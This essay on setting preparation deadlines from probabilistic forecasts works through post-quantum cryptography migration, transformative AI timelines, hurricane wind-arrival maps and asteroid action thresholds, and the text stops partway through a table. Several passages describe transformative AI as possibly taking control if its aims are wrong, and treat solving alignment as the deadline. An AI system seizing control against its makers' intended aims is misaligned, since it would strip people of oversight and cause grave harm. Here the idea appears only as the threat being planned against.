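# Setting Preparation Deadlines for Threats of Uncertain Timing: The Most Likely Date or the Date Risk Becomes Non-Negligible

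## From a forecast to a deadline

Some threats may arrive in three years, in thirty or never, and guarding against them takes years. Planners have to choose a date for finishing that work (the preparation deadline) without knowing when the threat will become real (the arrival date). Forecasters can seldom name the arrival date and usually give probabilities spread over many years, so planners need a rule for turning those probabilities into a deadline.

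Planners can use two simple rules to turn a forecast into a deadline. Most-likely-date planning sets the deadline at the year with the highest probability of arrival. The term is also used loosely for planning around another central estimate, such as the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Threshold planning sets the deadline at the date when the total probability of arrival passes a level chosen in advance, often a low one such as 10%. Some planners don't use a single date and instead weigh every possible arrival date by its probability, or delay the costly part of the work until warning signs appear.

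Two technologies currently raise this problem. The first is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), a so far hypothetical machine that could break the public-key cryptography now protecting websites, messages and software updates. Replacing that cryptography with methods designed to resist quantum computers, known as post-quantum migration, takes years because software libraries, security hardware, digital certificates and network protocols must all support the new methods. Another reason is that an organisation's upgrade may depend on when its suppliers update their products, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

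Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, including by taking control if its aims are wrong. Preparing for it takes years because much of the useful work pays off slowly. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertain AI forecasts, gives examples that include foundational research, training students and founding new research fields.

Experts disagree widely about both arrival dates. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most industry experts expect a CRQC, possibly as soon as the 2030s, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO: Federal Agencies Not Ready for Quantum Threat*. Their estimates differ because nobody knows how fast the number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits) will grow or how many an attack will need.

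### Reading a forecast

The forecast below is invented and describes no real threat.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2030 | 4% | 7.5% |
| 2031 | 6% | 13.5% |
| 2032 | 8% | 21.5% |
| 2033 | 9% | 30.5% |
| 2034 | 8% | 38.5% |
| 2035 | 7% | 45.5% |
| 2036 | 6% | 51.5% |
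| Later or never | 48.5% | |

The middle column gives the yearly probability, which is the chance, judged from today, that the arrival date falls in that year. The right-hand column gives the cumulative probability, the running total of the yearly ones. By the end of 2030, for instance, it is 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.5%.

The most likely date, or mode, is the year with the highest yearly probability. Here it is 2033, with 9%, so there is a 91% chance that the threat arrives in some other year or not at all. The median is the date by which the threat is as likely as not to have arrived. The running total of the yearly probabilities passes 50% during 2036, so the median is three years after the mode. A threshold date is defined in the same way, but with a figure lower than 50%. The 1% date falls in 2028, the 5% date in 2030 and the 10% date in 2031.

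Each of these dates becomes a deadline once the planner aims to be ready by the start of that year. The chance of being too late is then the cumulative probability at the end of the previous year. Being ready by the start of 2033, the most likely year, leaves a 21.5% chance that the threat has already arrived. Being ready by the start of 2031 leaves a 7.5% chance, which is below 10% because the cumulative probability crosses 10% only during 2031. A planner who aims for the median and is ready by the start of 2036 accepts a 45.5% chance of being too late. Using "most likely date" loosely to mean the median can therefore more than double the risk compared with using it strictly to mean the most likely year.

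The yearly probabilities fall after 2033, but the danger to someone still waiting for the threat hardly does. If it has not arrived by the start of 2036, 45.5% of the original possibilities have been ruled out. The 6% for that year is then a share of the remaining 54.5%, or about 11%. The same calculation at the start of 2033 gives 9 out of 78.5, or about 11.5%.

Unlike the mode and the low thresholds, the median also depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to "never". If the forecaster moved two percentage points from 2036 to "never", the total at the end of 2036 would be 49.5%. If everything in the last row also meant "never", the forecast would have no median, but the mode would still be 2033 and the 10% date would still fall in 2031.

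### A real forecast

Ord's example was Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The most likely year in the forecast was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

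The forecast is much more lopsided than the invented one, with a steep rise on the left and a very long tail on the right, so its mode falls early. The 10% date was 2027 and the mode was 2028, so the strict versions of the two planning rules were only a year apart. The median was 2030, and a planner who used it as the "likely" date would have accepted nearly twice as much risk as one who used the mode.

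Ord also divided Kokotajlo's probabilities among US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The most likely single year is 2028, in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, from 2029 to 2033. The "most likely date" therefore depends partly on the length of the periods the forecaster compares. A threshold date avoids this problem because the cumulative probability by a given date is the same however the years are grouped.

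Newspapers have mixed these statistics up. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct several articles. One complaint was that The Washington Post had compared the group's old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months. Starting the comparison from 2027, the year in the scenario's title, makes the shift look about a year longer than it was.

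The forecast is now out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the same group in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The older forecast is still a good example of how far apart one person's mode, median and low threshold can be.

A forecast also has to be about the right event. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people who discuss AI dates may mean when a system with certain abilities is developed, when it first has large effects on the physical world, or when human decisions stop affecting the outcome. These dates can be years apart. A preparation deadline depends on the last moment when finished preparations would still help.

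Ord picked transformative AI for this reason, and a reader objected that nobody could check such a milestone because people might argue for years over whether AI "could take over". Ord replied in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, granting that the definition was vague but explaining that the forecast was meant to find out by when people must have solved alignment (the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend) or paused development. A checkable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how that milestone relates to the deadline. Ord's choice seems right for planning, although two forecasters may use the same words for different events. The CRQC is a clearer milestone because a machine either can or cannot break a given key, though its owner might keep that ability secret.

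### Lead time

To decide when to begin, a planner needs both the deadline and the lead time, which is how long the protective work takes. The latest start date is the deadline minus the lead time, so a three-year error in the lead time shifts that date as much as a three-year error in the forecast.

Large technical and social changes take a long time. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptography standards, past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full integration. Manufacturers had to build the new algorithms into products, and organisations had to buy those products and fit them into existing systems. NIST issued its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so a transition of similar length would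 end between 2034 and 2044. Official US deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035.

The figures for AI are rougher. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. He also recalls first meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Nobody knows how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, and neither example measures that. The work may have no definite end.

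### Mosca's inequality

In cryptography, some of the harm begins before the arrival date, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and read it once a CRQC exists. This is called harvest now, decrypt later. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns attackers have already adopted the tactic. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport images and facial scans to an outside firm for identity checks. An attacker could store that traffic now, and customers whose facial data leaks in ten years cannot replace it as they would a password.

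Michele Mosca, a researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, supplied the standard way of reckoning with this. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable cryptography before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still where they need long-term confidentiality. Mosca's inequality puts the argument into three quantities:

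- *x*, the number of years for which the data must stay secret
- *y*, the number of years the migration will take
- *z*, the number of years until a CRQC arrives

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the organisation is already late. Suppose it starts migrating today. It will still send some data under the old encryption until the migration ends in *y* years, and the last of that data must stay secret for another *x* years. If the CRQC arrives before those *x* + *y* years are up, anyone who recorded the data can read it while it still matters. The latest safe start is therefore *x* + *y* years before the CRQC arrives.

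Writing for general readers in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), Mosca asked what people would do if they learned that someone would soon invent a universal lock pick, and answered that they would change their locks before the first break-in. The comparison explains *y* well but leaves out *x*, because a burglar with a new lock pick cannot steal what a house contained years earlier, while an attacker with stored traffic can do something very similar.

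The inequality is hard to apply because it treats *z* as a known number, when planners have only a forecast. Mosca's abstract, for example, estimates the chance that RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption, will be broken by a given date. A planner has to choose one date from the forecast to use as *z*, and the two planning rules give different dates. To see when this matters, suppose that the invented forecast has a 10% date of 2031 and a mode of 2033, and that migration takes four years.

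The first case is data that must stay secret for five years. The latest safe start is 2031 − 5 − 4 = 2022 using the 10% date and 2033 − 5 − 4 = 2024 using the mode. Both years have passed, so under either rule an organisation should start at once. If it starts at the beginning of 2027, it will finish at the beginning of 2031, and the last data it sends under the old encryption will need protection until the beginning of 2036. On the invented forecast, there is a 45.5% chance that a CRQC arrives before then. For data sent at the beginning of 2027, the chance is 13.5%, since its secrecy period ends in 2032. Migration cannot protect data that attackers have already recorded, but each year of delay adds another year's data, at higher risk than the previous year's.

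A digital signature shows who issued a message, document or software update, and whether anyone has altered it since. Signatures differ in that they keep nothing secret, so an attacker gains nothing by storing them to decrypt later. The danger starts when someone can use a CRQC to forge new signatures, for instance on a false driving licence or a malicious update. With *x* at zero, the latest safe start is 2031 − 4 = 2027 by the 10% date and 2033 − 4 = 2029 by the mode. Under the first rule, work must begin now, while the second allows a two-year wait that raises the chance of being too late from 7.5% to 21.5%.

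Setting *x* to zero is a simplification, because some signatures have to last. The NSA also warns of "trust now, exploit later" threats. A contract may need to be credible decades after the parties sign it, and a device that cannot take updates will rely on its built-in signing key for as long as it is in service. If such a device must work for five years, those years must be added to the sum, as a secrecy period would be, and the latest safe start dates move back to 2022 and 2024.

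A longer migration has the same effect. If replacing signatures took ten years, which is the short end of NIST's historical range, the two rules would give start dates of 2021 and 2023, and the choice between them would again make no difference to what the organisation should do now. For a planner using this forecast at the beginning of 2027, the rules conflict over whether to start immediately only when *x* and *y* total at least four years but less than six. With a smaller total, both rules allow some delay, and the mode allows two years more.

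## The case for planning around the most likely date

Few people argue openly that a deadline should fall on the most likely year. Planning around a central date is mostly a habit among journalists, budget planners and committees, who need one date and use the one when experts expect the threat to arrive. That date is often closer to the median than to the most likely year.

People preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption long used 2035 as the usual date. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a working assumption, common until recently, that such a computer would exist by 2035 and that the new cryptography had to be in place before then. Bobier, Fouilloux and colleagues (2025) at the Boston Consulting Group gave executives the same date in *How Quantum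 Computing Will Upend Cybersecurity*. They expected the machines "sometime around 2035" and put the chance of their breaking RSA-2048 by that year at better than 50%. According to ExecutiveBiz, Garfield Jones, who led post-quantum work at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency before joining the security company QuSecure, wrote in August 2026 that assessments now point to 2029 and that agencies still budgeting for the older date are behind.

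The habit also affects how people read other deadlines. When Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that they would finish migrating by 2029, headline writers took this to mean that a CRQC would arrive that year. Thom Wiggers corrected them in PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines*, explaining that the companies had not predicted a CRQC by 2029 but could no longer confidently rule one out.

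Planning around the most likely date can still mean starting early. Bobier and colleagues told companies to start at once, because migration is slow. A careful defender would therefore agree that slow work must begin early, and would argue only that the deadline for finishing it should be the most likely date, since an earlier deadline wastes money, locks in poor remedies, damages credibility and makes coordination harder.

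### Money and attention

A planner responsible for ten unrelated threats, each with a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, can expect one of them, on average, to arrive by then. If the planner finishes all ten defences by 2031, about nine will not be needed yet. If the budget covers only three, calling all ten urgent doesn't help the planner choose which three. Central dates at least put the threats in some order. However, a planner who postpones all ten defences has a 65% chance of facing at least one threat unprepared.

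The best evidence that excessive caution misdirects money comes from health regulation. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser studied how US agencies estimated cancer risks. Assessors chose a cautious value at each step, and the overestimates multiplied. Doubling each of five independent factors, for example, makes the final estimate 32 times too high. The exaggeration also varied between risks, which can lead regulators to restrict the wrong substance. If substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A planner could make the same mistake by using a very early date for a threat that gets a lot of attention and the most likely date for one that gets little.

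Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, makes a similar complaint about computer security in *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*. He compares the quantum threat to a 1,350-ton German gun of the Second World War, which took at least 2,000 men to bring into operation, fired about 50 shells at Sevastopol and missed one fort with all 13 shots aimed at it. He argues that famous but impractical attacks likewise draw resources away from the ordinary software flaws that criminals use every day. Van Meter, a quantum computing researcher, replied in *Bollocks* (2025) that Gutmann was badly wrong about the forecast but largely right about priorities, since weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption rank low among a company's security worries.

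However, Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended that regulators use the probability-weighted average rather than the most likely estimate, because the most likely estimate leaves out the chance that the danger is much greater. In their example, a chemical has a 90% chance of causing one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance of causing ten. The most likely figure is one, but the average is 1.9. Their criticism of cautious estimates also applies less to a threshold date stated with its probability, because planners can use a 10% date without believing that the threat will arrive then.

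Finishing late can also cost more. Bobier and colleagues estimate that post-quantum migration would cost a company with a $1 billion annual IT budget about $25 million if it started early, and about $50 million by 2035 if it delayed. These are a consultancy's projections, based partly on the year-2000 software repairs. They also suggest that only about 10% of applications are critical enough to need immediate upgrades, so a planner short of money could set an early deadline for those and a later one for the rest.

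### Immature remedies

Early action can also commit an organisation to a remedy that later fails. SIKE, based on a 2011 design called SIDH, was a candidate post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key over a public connection. NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its standardisation process on 5 July 2022. Within weeks, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Castryck and Decru, showed how to break it without a quantum computer. Running on one core of an ordinary processor, their program recovered a key in about 62 minutes at SIKE's lowest security level and in 20 hours 37 minutes at its highest.

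In SIKE, each private key encodes a secret route through a huge network of elliptic curves. Each party publishes the curve at the end of its route and, so that the two routes can be combined, also publishes where the route sends certain agreed points. Castryck and Decru used those extra points to recover the route in stages:

1. The attacker guesses the first short stretch of the route.
2. From the guess and the published points, the attacker computes a chain of maps between more complicated surfaces.
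3. If the guess is right, the chain ends in a surface that splits into two elliptic curves, by a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. A wrong guess almost never has this result.
4. The attacker keeps the right guess and moves on to the next stretch.

At the lowest security level the secret has 3¹³⁷ possible values, but the basic attack needs only about 300 of these tests. An organisation that had rushed to replace RSA with SIKE alone would have swapped a possible future weakness for one that attackers could exploit immediately. Other schemes failed too, and Gutmann counts nearly half of NIST's post-quantum candidates as broken.

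SIKE never became a standard, though. Cloudflare notes that researchers already had doubts about those extra points, and that these doubts led NIST to hold the method back for further evaluation. NIST issued its 2024 standards after an eight-year competition. Organisations can also combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The SIKE break is therefore a strong reason not to rely on an unproven method alone, but a weak reason to delay migrating to the standardised methods.

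Those standards have another drawback, which is size. Cloudflare's comparison shows what an organisation might gain by waiting for better digital signatures:

| Signature method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Wide availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, which a CRQC could break | 32 | 64 | Now |
| ML-DSA-44, standardised in 2024 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Spreading now |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | Not before 2033 |
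| MAYO-one | 1,420 | 454 | Not before 2034 |
| SQIsign I | 65 | 148 | Unlikely before 2035 |

An ML-DSA signature is about 38 times as long as the one it replaces, and designers of many existing protocols assumed that signatures would be small. The later methods also have faults. SQIsign, for example, takes about 300 times as long as ML-DSA to produce a signature. Still, a planner who expected a CRQC in 2035 had some reason to hope for a better choice.

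Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, had planned along similar lines. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), he describes an unpublished draft that advised organisations to replace key exchange immediately, since attackers can record traffic now, but to use the remaining years to adapt protocols to larger signatures. He abandoned the draft in April 2026, after deciding that the work had to finish by 2029 instead of 2035. He now advised putting large signatures into places designed for small ones. Web certificates were the main exception, because their redesign was far enough along.

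The draft was a sensible use of central-date planning, because it delayed only the work that would benefit from delay. But it depended on the date not changing, and when the target moved six years closer, there was no longer time for the careful redesign. Cloudflare had a similar experience. In 2024, its *A look at the latest post-quantum signature standardization candidates* said signatures were less urgent than key exchange and had to be settled by the time a quantum computer arrived. By mid-2026, the company had decided to use ML-DSA and finish by 2029.

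Cloudflare would now advise against waiting even if the 2035 deadline still held. Large systems have to accept both old and new signatures during the transition, which lets an attacker force a connection back to the old kind. Protection is complete only once operators switch off the old signatures, so introducing a better method in 2034 would be too late for 2035.

Some organisations do part of the work early and delay the rest. Sigstore (2025), a project that helps developers sign software, warned that deciding too soon could leave it with technical debt, meaning design choices that are hard to undo. It planned to let users sign with post-quantum keys as soon as possible, but to wait for reliable, vetted code before changing its own services.

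### Dates that pass without incident

A deadline can also damage the reputation of whoever announces it. In the essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord observes that academics may name a year as a median estimate, while most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people know the year from the scenario titled "AI 2027". If transformative AI takes much longer, people working on its risks could lose influence because others consider their ideas discredited.

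Nichols and Zeckhauser saw the same danger in regulation, where officials who learn that risk estimates are inflated may discount them and rely instead on what seems affordable or politically convenient. Quantum computing already has a reputation for missed dates. Schneier (2018) remarked in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* that practical machines always seemed to be ten years away, "which means no one has any idea".

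A later date makes a false alarm less likely, but the most likely date helps less than one might expect. In the invented forecast, the threat has an 86.5% chance of not arriving by the end of 2031, the 10% date. That chance is 69.5% for 2033, the most likely date, and 48.5% for 2036, the median. A planner who cared only about avoiding false alarms would choose a date far later than any of these, but would also lose credibility if the threat arrived first.

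Ord's warning applies to naming any single year, whether it is a central estimate or an early one. It is better to publish the probability along with the date. Wiggers suggests that each organisation set its own "Q-Day", the date by which the risk of a CRQC exceeds what it is willing to accept. If 2029 passes without a CRQC, a company that said only that it couldn't rule out that year won't have been proved wrong. Judging by the headlines, many people will miss this distinction, so organisations that set early deadlines will probably still lose some credibility.

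### A shared date

Cryptography protects connections between organisations, so they have to change it together. A browser cannot reject old signatures until most websites have new ones, and a supplier is more likely to build a product when many customers want it at the same time. One supplier quoted in Inside Quantum Technology's *Quantum security experts are in step with NSA's PQC timeline* said the NSA's 2035 deadline for national security systems had "helped align our priorities". The most likely date is also easy to explain, because it is when experts expect the threat. To agree on the date when risk becomes non-negligible, agencies first have to agree on how much risk to accept, and they may have good reasons to disagree.

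Coordination requires a common date, but 2031 works as well as 2035 once everyone knows it. Cloudflare reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set a 2031 deadline. Other targets now range from about 2029 to 2035, and The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* (2026) found broad agreement on starting to plan despite those differences. Finishing together is harder, so the differences may still cause trouble when early movers depend on late ones. Agencies and suppliers that had long budgeted for 2035 also have to revise their budgets.

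### When the threat may never arrive

All four arguments show that finishing early has drawbacks. To set a deadline, a planner must weigh those drawbacks against the harm of finishing late, which the most likely date does not take into account. Two threats could have the same forecast and cost the same to prepare for, even though one would cause a day's inconvenience and the other a catastrophe. Planning around the most likely date would give both the same deadline. The harms of finishing early and late might happen to balance at a central date (they do at the median if each year too early does exactly as much harm as each year too late), but the arguments give no reason to expect that.

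The problem is clearest when the threat will probably never arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 60% chance and each year from 2027 to 2046 a 2% chance. There is no median date, and no year in that range is more likely than another. A planner who acts on the most likely outcome would do nothing, however severe the threat, even though the chance of arrival reaches 10% by the end of 2031 and 40% by the end of 2046.

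A defender could assume the threat will arrive and use the most likely year as the deadline. That would work whenever one year is more likely than any other, but the deadline would stay the same even if the total chance of arrival fell from 40% to 0.4%.

People don't usually plan for serious risks around the most likely outcome. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that many would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the average loss is only $100 and the house will almost certainly not burn. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord calls this irresponsible, even though the mayor is acting on the most likely outcome.

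Some people who doubt that anyone will build a CRQC also reject the rule. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, a cryptography mailing list reply to Gutmann's draft slides, Hallam-Baker (2024) thought that anyone betting on quantum computers would probably lose money, but still gave them at least a 1% chance. Even if none is ever built, migration need not be a complete waste. Trail of Bits' *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* (2024) argues that the new standards are safer and more flexible than the old ones, though users would have to put up with larger signatures.

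Farrell (2024), replying on the same list, mostly agreed with Gutmann and thought the threat very unlikely. Farrell still thought the potential harm was large enough to justify combining old and new methods for key exchange, but wished people would relax about signatures.

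## The case for planning from the date the risk becomes non-negligible

Threshold planning applies the attitude of someone buying fire insurance to the choice of a deadline. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Finishing late does far more harm than finishing early.
2. Nobody can hurry the preparation at the end, so a planner who waits until the threat is obviously close will finish late.
3. The chance that the threat arrives early is higher than the planner is willing to tolerate.

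If all three hold, the deadline should fall at the early end of the forecast. Let *F*(*t*) be the cumulative probability of arrival by date *t*, and let *p* be the highest chance of being too late that the planner will accept. The preparation deadline is the latest *t* for which *F*(*t*) is no greater than *p*, and work must start one lead time earlier. This deadline does not depend on the most likely date. In the invented forecast, the most likely year could move from 2033 to 2040 without changing the deadline for a *p* of 10%, as long as the probabilities up to 2031 stayed the same.

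A threat may satisfy only some of the premises. A frost will kill a gardener's tomatoes, so covering them too late is much worse than covering them too early, but the job takes ten minutes and the gardener can wait for the evening forecast. The premises also don't determine how early the deadline should be. That depends on how much worse it is to be late than early, and a planner who can quantify both harms can calculate *p*.

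### Valsorda's bet

Valsorda made this argument for cryptography in April 2026, in the essay where he gave up on redesigning protocols before the new signatures arrived. He was addressing colleagues, and the managers who approve their work, who might think the quantum threat could be serious or nothing. Valsorda replied that this uncertainty is enough reason to prepare, because waiting makes sense only if they are sure that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will not exist in 2030.

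Valsorda admits that he does not understand all the physics and relies on people who do, such as the Google security specialists Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, who gave 2029 as their deadline. Another is the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who drew a parallel with 1939 and 1940, when physicists stopped publishing their research on nuclear fission. Valsorda argues that a non-expert who hears such warnings cannot justify putting the chance below 1%. Even if the most likely outcome were no cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) in our lifetimes, that would be irrelevant, he says, because users want much better than even odds of being secure. Cryptographers are used to far stricter limits. Valsorda agreed with a reviewer who objected to a design that gave an attacker about one chance in 537 million after an enormous computation, because the usual target is about one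 in 4.3 billion.

Taken literally, the bet would justify preparing for almost any threat, since nobody can be 100% sure of anything about 2030. Valsorda's argument therefore depends on the 1% figure, which is a claim about the forecast and not about what risk to accept. A manager could agree that the chance is at least 1%, be willing to run a 10% risk, and wait. Valsorda's comparison with cryptographers' usual limits doesn't settle how much risk to accept, because those limits apply to attacks whose odds mathematicians can calculate, and nobody can estimate the arrival of a new machine to one part in a billion. His argument does shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait, though sceptics such as Gutmann would dispute his choice of experts.

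Valsorda's examples support the first two premises. SHA-256, a method of fingerprinting data, was close to a drop-in replacement for the weaker SHA-1, yet the change still "took forever". Some processors can prove to a remote user which software they are running, but the proof relies on keys that a CRQC could break. Valsorda had heard of no progress in replacing those keys and thinks the hardware may miss the deadline. Other systems, including cryptocurrencies, identify users by their keys. If a CRQC arrived before those systems had migrated, their operators would have to either leave users open to attack or lock them out.

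An early deadline has its own drawbacks. Combining old and new signatures would guard against another failure like SIKE, but Valsorda now advises against it in most cases. A draft standard lists 18 types of combined key, and he thinks working out how to handle them would waste time that engineers no longer have. He accepts the risk that someone will break the new signatures with an ordinary computer first.

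Threshold planning gives little guidance once the chosen date is too close to meet. In the invented forecast, an organisation that starts a four-year migration at the beginning of 2027 will finish at the beginning of 2031, with a 7.5% chance of being too late. If it tolerates only a 1% chance, its deadline is the beginning of 2028, which it cannot meet. It can start at once and decide what to leave out, as Valsorda did, but the rule does not help with that decision.

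### Each organisation's own date

Wiggers, writing for PQShield, says each organisation sets its own Q-Day according to how much risk it will tolerate, a threshold Valsorda leaves open. Two organisations can therefore accept the same forecast and choose different deadlines. On the invented forecast, one that tolerates a 1% risk must be ready by the beginning of 2028, while one that tolerates 20% has until the beginning of 2032.

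An organisation may also need several dates. Wiggers cites Schmieg's observation that the cost of a CRQC will affect how it is used. The owner of a slow, expensive machine would use it to break keys that expose many victims at once, such as those that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites. Cheap, fast machines would make it worthwhile to decrypt stored traffic in bulk. An organisation that holds a high-value key should therefore set an earlier date for it than for its other systems.

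Wiggers does not know whether Google's and Cloudflare's 2029 targets reflect a 1% chance or a 10% chance, because neither company has published its full calculation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the urgency comes from the forecast and how much from a low tolerance for risk. PQShield sells post-quantum products and offers them at the end of the article, so it benefits when customers choose early dates. The definition is neutral, though, and an organisation with little to lose could use it to justify waiting.

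Both men assume that the planner controls the finishing date. Neha Narula, who studies digital currencies, drops that assumption in *bitcoin and quantum computing* (2026). She measures the threat to Bitcoin as the chance that a CRQC appears by a given date times the chance that Bitcoin has not upgraded by then. She puts the first chance at 10% by 2030, after a co-author of a Google paper suggested that he would not bet against it. The second is hard to judge because Bitcoin's users may not agree to do anything. If it were 50%, the combined risk would be 5%.

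Planners who allow for delay need an earlier deadline. Suppose a planner using the invented forecast tolerates a 10% risk and aims to be ready by the beginning of 2031, but has an even chance of finishing two years late. The chance of being too late is 7.5% if the work finishes on time and 21.5% if it doesn't, which averages to 14.5%. Aiming for the beginning of 2030 lowers the average to 8.5%, which is within the planner's tolerance.

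### From 2051 to 2026

JJ Hepburn made a similar allowance for AI in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a post for the LessWrong and Effective Altruism forums. The calculation starts in 2021 and has four steps:

1. Assume a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2036.
2. Take 2036 as the due date, because planning for the median leaves too great a chance of being late.
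3. Subtract five years for turning a solution on a whiteboard into one that developers have put into use. The solution is now due in 2031.
4. Halve the ten years between 2021 and 2031, because projects usually overrun. The working target becomes 2026.

A forecast with a median 30 years away has led to a plan for the next five years. Hepburn chose the numbers to make the demonstration easy, and the 10% date now looks late compared with the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026.

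Much of the change comes from the allowances rather than the threshold. Applied to the median, the same steps give 2046 after subtracting five years, and a working target of mid-2033 after halving the 25 years from 2021. Switching from the median to the 10% date therefore brings the working target forward by about seven and a half years. Someone who planned around the median but allowed for overruns would also have had to hurry.

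Readers of the post questioned whether anyone could finish so early. One doubted that people could trust a method worked out in 2026 to work on the systems of 2050, because researchers learn how AI behaves as it grows more capable. That reader wanted to develop the theory now and adapt it along the way. Hepburn answered that 2050 was only the median estimate and that AI might come much sooner. That is a reason to want an early solution, but it doesn't show how researchers could produce one before they have the systems they need to test it on.

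Another comment included the argument that most newcomers should ignore the early dates and spend several years building their skills, since they would achieve more as senior researchers. The commenter thought this only partly right, because people may learn nearly as much by working on a five-year plan. Both objections concern the first premise. Working too early may waste more than money if the work turns out worse, or if it uses up years in which people could have become better at it.

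### Hurricane winds

Weather forecasters publish both early and central estimates of when a storm's winds will arrive. Emergency managers on the US coast use arrival times to decide when to begin and finish evacuations. Most preparation becomes too dangerous or difficult once sustained winds reach tropical-storm force, about 39 miles per hour. Many officials used to work out the arrival time from the official forecast as though the forecast were certain, and they risked running out of time if the storm sped up or grew.

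The National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (2019) describes two maps that replace that single time. Forecasters generate 1,000 plausible versions of the storm from the official forecast and the errors in past forecasts. The "earliest reasonable" map shows the time before which the winds have no more than a 10% chance of starting. The "most likely" map shows the time that the winds are equally likely to arrive before or after, which is the median rather than the mode.

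The Center makes the earliest reasonable time its primary graphic and recommends that people with a low tolerance for risk finish their preparations by then. It offers the later time to those willing to risk being caught unprepared, and it does not order emergency managers to use either map. *NHC’s Experimental Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (Berg, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that drew only 79 replies from emergency managers and broadcast meteorologists. Among the managers, no answer on which version to show the public won a majority.

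The maps also cover threats that may never arrive. They show times only for places with at least a 5% chance of such winds in the next five days. A place with a 6% chance overall can never reach a cumulative 10%, so the percentages on the two maps are presumably shares of the scenarios in which the winds do arrive. The Center thus uses one threshold to decide which places get a date and another to set it. A planner facing a threat that will probably never come could likewise first decide whether the total chance justifies preparing, and then how early to finish.

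Berg gives the example of Hurricane Matthew and West Palm Beach, Florida, using the forecast of Monday 3 October 2016. Someone who treated the official track as certain would have expected no tropical-storm-force winds there. The earliest reasonable arrival time for those winds was midnight at the start of Thursday, the most likely was 2 pm that day, and they began at 5 pm. Preparing by the early deadline would have left 17 hours to spare, and preparing by the later one would still have left three. One storm is little evidence of which deadline is better, since the early one, set at a 10% risk, should come before the winds about nine times in ten.

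The main public evaluation of the graphic, Responsive Management's *Public Survey on the National Hurricane Center's Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force-Winds Product* (2018), is an opinion survey of 2,180 residents of coastal states, each of whom saw one version. Between 60% and 63% rated it excellent for usefulness, clarity, readability and effectiveness, and 53% for reliability. About 15% found something unclear or confusing. The ratings show that most respondents found the graphic easy to use, but they don't show that users finished their preparations any sooner.

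### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Two international bodies have agreed in advance on the probabilities at which they will act against an asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects the world's observatories and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up mostly of space agencies, considers missions to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) gives three thresholds:

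| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Authorities begin planning for emergencies on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
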